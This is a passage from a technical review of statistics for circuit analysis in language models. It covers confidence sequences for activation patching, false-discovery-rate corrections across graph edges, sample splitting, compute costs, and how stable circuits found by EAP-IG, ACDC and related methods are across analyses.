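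Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), applies this approach to patching. CIF estimates an average score between 0 and 1 over a declared distribution of prompts and interventions. It reports a confidence sequence, an interval updated after every prompt. With at least 95% probability, all these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point.

The simpler of its two constructions divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes, allotting 6δ/(π²n²) to size n so that the total is δ. At 2,000 prompts, the interval extends 0.070 to either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for an interval planned for exactly 2,000 prompts. The construction allows for the greatest variation possible in scores between 0 and 1, even when the actual scores barely vary.

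The betting construction adapts to the actual variation. For every candidate value m of the true average, it starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each score B by

1 + λ(B − m),

where λ depends only on earlier scores. A 95% interval consists of all values of m whose capital is still below 20. For circuits in GPT-2 small, the betting intervals extended only about 0.005 to either side at 2,000 prompts.

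Asiaee used this method to certify, after 102 prompts, that a 13-head circuit for indirect objects restores at least 90% of the normal score on average. A circuit with only three name mover heads met the same standard after 110 prompts. Both certificates can be correct because both sets of heads can be sufficient in this sense, so the certificate does not show which circuit is complete or whether the other ten heads matter. Asiaee acknowledges that CIF addresses estimation, not identification.

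The main text correctly reports that the betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 100% of runs and never fell below their nominal level. The 93.0% figure is lower than the 95% level used in the paper's other experiments, but the appendix shows that it comes from intervals with a nominal level of 90%, in an experiment that checked the result after every ten samples. At the 95% level, the lowest coverage was 96.6%. Asiaee tested this on an image classifier, not on GPT-2.

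CIF also lets researchers oversample interventions that seem to cause failures without changing the quantity they estimate. It multiplies each score by an importance weight, which is the intervention's declared probability divided by its sampling probability. If an intervention makes up 1% of the declared distribution but 10% of the sample, each of its scores gets a weight of 0.1. To limit the weights, CIF always draws part of the sample from the declared distribution. If that part is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

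In Asiaee's comparison over five random seeds, this flexibility didn't reduce the median number of samples needed. Ruling out a false claim of high fidelity took 88 samples with ordinary sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from failures. Certifying a true claim took 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the sampler that learned from failures.

### From one circuit to every edge

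CIF uses the Bonferroni correction when testing many components. For 32,491 edges at a level of 10%, the capital for each edge would have to reach about 325,000. Replacing Bonferroni with e-BH, as Asiaee suggests, would lower this threshold to 1,625 if there were 200 discoveries. Because capital grows roughly exponentially with the number of prompts, the lower threshold would reduce the number of prompts needed by about 42%.

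The change is simple in principle, since the capital is already an e-value. But Asiaee limits λ to between −1/2 and 1/2, which works well for circuits that restore nearly the whole score and badly for edges with small effects. Suppose a researcher measures an edge's effect as a share of GPT-2 small's average logit difference, clips it at ±100%, and rescales it to between 0 and 1. The edge in the earlier table would then need about 8,800 prompts for its capital to reach 1,625, even if the researcher bet in only one direction. Clipping the effect at ±0.25 logits instead would reduce this to about 690. Allowing larger values of λ would also help, as long as the capital could never become negative.

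### Searching and testing on the same prompts

None of these procedures corrects for a shortlist chosen using the same data as the test. Sargsyan (2025) writes in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that "No amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value". Suppose all 32,491 null hypotheses are true, and a researcher patches every edge on 200 prompts and shortlists the 300 edges with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the largest of the 300 will be about 0.009. If the researcher then runs BH at 10% on the shortlist as if it contained the only hypotheses, BH keeps all 300 edges, and all of them are false discoveries.

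The remedy is sample splitting, in which the researcher searches on one set of prompts and tests on another. In the example, the new p-values for the 300 edges would not tend to be small, and BH would usually return an empty list. Splitting also makes real effects easier to confirm, because the correction covers 300 hypotheses instead of 32,491.

| Procedure | Limit for 200 out of 32,491 edges | Limit for 200 out of 300 edges |
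|---|---|---|
| BH | p below about 0.0006 | p below about 0.067 |
| BY | p below about 0.00006 | p below about 0.011 |
| e-BH | e above about 1,625 | e above 15 |

An edge that the search misses never gets tested, which makes the list less complete but does not raise the FDR.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a split of this kind on GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words, and the score was the log-probability of the right word. Huang removed each of the 144 heads one at a time on 100 prompts, chose the five with the largest effects, and measured their effects again on 100 new prompts. On the new prompts, removing one of the five lowered the score by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an average effect, which gives a p-value of 0.001.

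This supports a claim about the average of the five heads but doesn't control the share of false discoveries among them. Evidence that the heads were specific to copying was much weaker, with a p-value of 0.078 that rose to 0.274 in a larger run. Huang also found that existing code for removing a head acted at the wrong point, after the layer had mixed all the heads' outputs. Its results were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones, and running the same code on new prompts wouldn't fix that.

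Researchers who refine a circuit by hand often test one hypothesis, look at the result and think of another. BH doesn't suit this, because it requires all the p-values at once. Sargsyan uses an online procedure called LORD, which uses up some of the permitted error on each test and restores some after each discovery. In one illustration with a target of 5%, the first p-value must be below 0.00027 to count as a discovery, and the next, after a discovery, must be below 0.00247. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing everything at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%, while Sargsyan's system kept it near 1%. The guarantee requires the p-values of true nulls to be independent of the others, so each hypothesis must have its own test data. Such data is easier to get for circuits than in most sciences, since a researcher can generate new prompts almost for free.

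### FDR control for behaviours

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested e-BH with automated search in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, though they studied the behaviour of models and not their internals. They used language models to look for patterns such as the conditions under which an image generator draws too many cats of one colour. When the searching model reported patterns based only on its own judgement, the FDR ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the method.

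Madras and colleagues then reserved half of the queries for testing the proposed patterns on new outputs, and applied e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. This brought the FDR down to around the target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Some of that loss presumably came from having only half as many queries for the search. Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so the team estimated the share of reported patterns that were false by retesting each one on 100 new queries.

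The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries. Ordinary e-BH requires a limit on the number of hypotheses before the search starts, and a generous limit raises the evidence each one needs. DISCO instead uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. That number could depend on the results, which would undermine the e-BH proof, so the standard version restricts what information the search receives. The searching model receives only rough categories of evidence, and it can't retest a hypothesis that has reached an e-value of 50 or had three rounds of testing. DISCO found more true patterns than the comparable methods with an FDR guarantee.

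DISCO would add little to a scan of every edge, because the graph fixes the number of hypotheses in advance. It would be more useful in a search over paths or groups of heads, where there are far more possible hypotheses than anyone could test.

### What it would cost to test every edge

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* notes that the number of runs is roughly the number of prompts times the number of components. With shared prompts and BY, 282 prompts for each of 32,491 edges require about 9.2 million patched runs. Separate prompts would allow BH with only 204 prompts per edge, but the extra unpatched runs bring the total to about 20 million. Sharing prompts therefore takes fewer runs, even with BY's stricter limit.

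Either number is manageable for GPT-2 small. Huang's main experiment took 199 seconds on an Apple laptop's CPU, for what must have been roughly 70,000 short runs. At that speed, 9.2 million runs would take a little over seven hours. A day is a more realistic estimate, because indirect object sentences are longer and patching an edge takes more computation than removing a head.

Larger models require much more computation. Llama-3-8B's graph has 25.7 million edges when token positions are treated separately. Patching each edge on 300 sentences of 15 tokens would take around 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or about two months on one modern graphics processor running efficiently. A well-funded laboratory could do that for one behaviour, but not routinely for hundreds.

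Combining approximation with sample splitting takes less compute. Attribution patching, the gradient method behind EAP, estimates the effect of patching every edge in one forward and one backward pass, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits. These estimates can be wrong, so p-values computed from them would apply to the approximation rather than the actual patching effects. But the estimates can be used to shortlist edges on the first set of prompts. Patching 300 shortlisted edges exactly on 1,000 new prompts takes only 300,000 runs, and BY or e-BH can then guarantee FDR control for the final list.

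No published study appears to have applied BH, BY or e-BH to the patching effects of a circuit's individual edges. Published studies have used FDR control inside networks to test other quantities, such as the weight-based connections in Wang's map of GPT-2 small and the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied BH to 18 intervention results from six models and three methods, and 14 remained significant at 5%, but each result concerned a whole set of components.

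## Do different analyses find the same edges?

Suppose two teams each publish a list of edges for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and both correctly claim an FDR of at most 10%. The teams sampled different sentences, and one patched with mean activations while the other used activations from other prompts. Each guarantee covers one analysis with its choices fixed, so a reader can't infer from the guarantees how many edges the two lists share.

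### How much should two correct lists overlap?

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two lists of edges with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 200 edges each, with 100 in common, have an index of 100/300, or 0.33.

Two lists can have low overlap even if neither is wrong. Suppose both lists contain only real edges, and each analysis independently finds any given real edge with probability p. A real edge is then on both lists with probability p² and on at least one with probability 2p − p², so the index will be about p/(2 − p).

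| Chance of finding each real edge | Expected Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 89% | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.90 |

An edge with an average effect of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.05 needed 204 prompts for a 50% chance of passing BH. If two teams each tested such edges with that many prompts, their lists could be free of false discoveries and still share only a third of their combined edges. More prompts would make the lists more similar if both teams tested the same null hypotheses. Teams that patch with different values are estimating different effects, so their lists may never converge.

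### New prompts

Most evidence on stability comes from EAP-IG, a gradient method that Hanna and colleagues introduced. It moves the input in small steps from the altered prompt to the original. At each step it computes a gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to an edge's value. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's value. The circuit consists of the edges for which this product, averaged over prompts, is largest.

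*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* first measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. The paper treats this as high variability, but a statistical test could easily detect such an edge, since ten independent prompts would give it an expected z-value of about 6. With EAP, the simpler gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

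To see how this affects whole circuits, the researchers drew 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. These are the average Jaccard indices for indirect objects:

| Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
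| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The first two columns should be similar, because resampling is meant to imitate drawing a fresh dataset of the same size. The gap between them suggests that the original and generated datasets differed in other ways. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment and on 15% with new datasets. The index of 0.39 was therefore measured on circuits that mostly failed to reproduce the model's answers.

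The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of its eight combinations of model and task, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard, with a perfect 1.00. Even that result is doubtful, because the paper reports a Kullback–Leibler divergence of exactly zero between circuit and model, which is hard to reconcile with the two giving different answers on 8% of prompts.

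Wu and colleagues trace some of the instability to the equal weight that EAP-IG gives every gradient. Suppose an edge's value rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three steps, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The edge changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 2/3, by the total rise, 5/3, and gets 10/9. EAP-IG would therefore rank this edge above one that changes the output by 1 and is correctly scored 1. (The paper's appendix gives both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the edge's value moved in that step.

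CEAP and EAP-IG were tested on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, for each of several tasks and models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful to the model.

Wu and colleagues also confirm that extreme faithfulness scores on single sentences usually occur where the full model's effect is close to zero. For one sentence, the relative error was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but about 80 with some larger circuits.

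The high overlap for paraphrases is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that different templates use almost disjoint circuits, because they compared circuits for single prompts and the table compares circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over a mixture of templates can be stable even if no template uses the average circuit. Differences between templates matter when someone applies a circuit to a new sentence. Wu and colleagues applied a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 12 percentage points, but the circuit favoured the wrong one by 22.

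### The same prompts with other settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, respectively, which gives almost no reason to prefer either.

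A larger comparison on GPT-2 small looks less discouraging. The researchers varied many settings at once and produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The published frequencies imply an average of at least 40 edges per circuit, and 330 random circuits of that size would have included more than 10,000 different edges. The circuits therefore came largely from the same small part of the graph, but the edges chosen within it varied much more. The paper lists only four edges that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, though a caption gives seven.

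### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether such differences affect what a circuit does. Each prompt lists five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and the model should then predict the target. The researchers used five conditions: four with words from different frequency bands in the training data, and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

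In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and pairs from different bands averaged 0.366. So changing the kind of word changed the circuit only slightly more than repeating the analysis did. Across the five models, 87–93% of the edges found in only one band appeared in just one of that band's three circuits.

The circuits nevertheless worked on one another's prompts. In the largest model, their accuracy was 88% on their own band and 86% on the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges shared by all five recovered only 14% in the largest model.

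This shared core may not be much smaller than a single circuit. When the researchers repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement, the shared cores had 28 to 367 edges and the circuits averaged 30 to 386. The core is probably a consensus version of the circuit rather than a small essential part of it.

Another of the paper's arguments is weaker than it looks. The researchers added each band's "specific" edges to the edges shared by all bands, and accuracy rose almost as much on other bands as on the band itself. But in all five models, the rise equals the entire accuracy gap between the edges shared by all bands and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added all the remaining edges, including many that several bands share, which would help explain why accuracy rose on every band. The direct tests of whole circuits on other bands don't have this problem.

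The researchers think many edges can substitute for one another. When either of two edges would be enough, a small difference in the data can determine which one ACDC deletes.

To check that their method could detect a real functional difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, separate removal tests confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on new datasets. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and their accuracy fell from 99.9% to 57.7% on the other rule. The method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but a partial difference in a pretrained model would be harder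 to find.

According to the power analysis, the main experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. It found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points when patching with values from other prompts. These were no longer significant when patching with means, and they shrank to at most 1.2 points when patching with zeros, though zeros left the larger models close to failure.

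The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide most of these differences. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the listed edges. Source-level evaluation also keeps every other outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge on the list. For the edges shared by all bands, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Anyone who publishes a list of edges should use edge-level evaluation, since source-level evaluation also tests thousands of edges that aren't on the list.

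### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale studied the effect of analytic choices more systematically, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale varied seven choices in combination, including the search objective, the replacement values, the evaluation metric, the size threshold and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale excluded one search objective because it crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold.

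The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. Much of this low overlap reflects differences in circuit size, which the thresholds determined. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. By Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, which limits the overlap in those pairs to at most 4%.

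Mahale also asked whether the differences would change what a company tells a regulator. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation of a high-risk system's general logic, so Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size class and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement, produced for 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, produced for 28%, attributed it to late layers.

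When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. That average includes 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges, which never disagreed. Among the smaller circuits, the rate calculated from the counts is about 45%, but 87% of those pairs are pairs of ten-edge circuits, which barely perform the task. Random circuits of equal size disagreed in 38% of all pairs.

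Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the overall rate from 73.2% to 59.4%, the largest reduction from any single choice. Fixing the random sample of prompts reduced it by only 0.09 percentage points, the smallest reduction. This difference is the most important result for FDR control, because a p-value accounts for chance in the sampling of prompts.

### Why the two studies disagree

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that circuits with different structures are functionally interchangeable, and Mahale concludes that they are not. Both used the same measure, how often two circuits are both right or both wrong on a prompt. The first study found agreement of 78–93% in models with at least 160 million parameters. Mahale found 60%, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. Kappa adjusts for chance:

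kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

The first study's figures look much less impressive after the same adjustment. Two circuits that are each right with probability a, and whose errors are unrelated, agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². The circuits in that study were right about 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, so chance alone would give agreement of roughly 77% to 92%. The observed range is barely higher, so the two studies had similar results on this measure.

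However, a kappa near zero is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. In Mahale's data, accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. The smallest circuits were close to chance at picking between two names, so their answers would be unrelated whatever edges they contained. Accurate circuits make few errors, and these probably occur on prompts where the two names score almost equally. Changing how the signals from outside the circuit are replaced could change which of these prompts the circuit gets wrong, even if the mechanism inside were the same.

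The studies also varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words in the inputs, kept the search method fixed, and chose thresholds that preserved most of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method and accepted circuits that performed badly. When the first study did replace ACDC with EAP-IG at the same circuit size, accuracy in the four larger models fell from 88–96% to 2–15%. Its data therefore suggest that circuits are often interchangeable across similar inputs but not across methods.

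A fairer comparison would run only Mahale's accurate circuits on the same new prompts, with the same replacement values, and compare their logit differences instead of whether their answers are correct. If the logit differences were correlated across prompts, the circuits would probably be versions of one mechanism despite making different errors.

### Keeping only the stable edges

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds stability into the search. Its method works with any circuit search, which it runs 1,000 times, each time on the dataset with a random part deleted. The method includes an edge in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and rules the edge out if more than τ of the runs leave it out. Otherwise the method abstains, and the edge stays out of the circuit.

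In their main experiments, on image classifiers, the method deletes each example with probability 0.6 and τ is 0.95. Suppose someone adds one example to the dataset. In 60% of runs the method deletes it again, and those runs look exactly like runs on the original data. The share of runs that select a given component can therefore change by at most 40 percentage points. With deletion probability p and r additions, removals or replacements, the share changes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ is still selected in at least half of the runs if

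τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2.

With these settings, the left side is 0.55 for one change and 0.31 for two, so the guarantee covers one change. The method estimates the shares from a limited number of runs, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

According to the paper's theorem, the method would also make the same decision again on the changed dataset, but the formula doesn't support this. For example, a search might select an edge unless one particular prompt is present. Without that prompt, every run selects the edge and the method certifies it. Once the prompt is added, only the 60% of runs that delete it select the edge. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method would now abstain.

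The guarantee also covers less than an ordinary replication may change. A second team with 1,000 new sentences may have changed all 1,000 prompts. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but by their formula, a guarantee for 59 requires deleting each prompt with a probability above 98.8%. The guarantee also assumes the same model, search method and settings, so it doesn't cover the choices that mattered most in Mahale's grid.

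The method looks useful for shortening a list of edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, whereas the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion probability and τ for each language task and reported the best configuration, which may explain some of the improvement.

The procedure doesn't test whether a stable edge has a real effect. Wu and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect stability score by returning the same circuit every time, whatever the task. Faulty code, like the misplaced head removal that Huang found, could also produce a stable but wrong circuit. An edge with a real but modest effect may appear in only half of the runs, and the procedure would leave it out.

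### Fixing the choices and reporting the alternatives

Pre-registration records a researcher's choices before anyone sees the results, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most attractive. Mahale registered the grid, the decision rules and the thresholds, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, and logged later deviations with their dates. A plan for testing a list of edges would need to specify the null hypothesis and any minimum effect, the prompt templates, the replacement values, the output score, and the correction with its target FDR.

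A registered choice may still be poor, and another team could register a different, equally reasonable plan. Mahale therefore proposes that companies list all defensible specifications and report how many lead to the same statement. At the loosest of the study's three tolerances, the most common statement must come from at least 80% of specifications, but here it came from 41%.

This share depends on what is on the list, because adding five near-copies of one setting would give that setting more weight. Thresholds can also give one metric more weight than the others. One of Mahale's four metrics accounted for 52% of the surviving circuits, because far more circuits failed the thresholds for the other three. The share is not the probability that a statement is true, and Mahale computes no p-values across specifications because they are not a random sample.

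Several analyses can also be combined in a way that keeps an error guarantee, but merging their lists of edges can break it. Suppose ten analyses each report the same 180 real edges and 20 false ones that no other analysis reports, so 10% of each list is false. Merging the lists gives 180 real edges and 200 false ones, which makes the merged list 53% false. Keeping only the edges that appear on all ten lists leaves the 180 real ones. In practice some false edges would recur, especially if the analyses shared prompts.

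If all ten analyses must agree, one badly chosen setting can rule out an edge. A researcher can instead test whether an edge has an effect in at least eight of the ten by multiplying its eighth-smallest p-value by three. If no more than seven of the effects are real, at least three null hypotheses are true, and at least one of their p-values must be among the eight smallest. An edge whose eighth-smallest p-value is 0.00001 would enter the BY correction with a p-value of 0.00003. BY would then control the FDR for the whole list of edges, however the ten analyses depend on one another.
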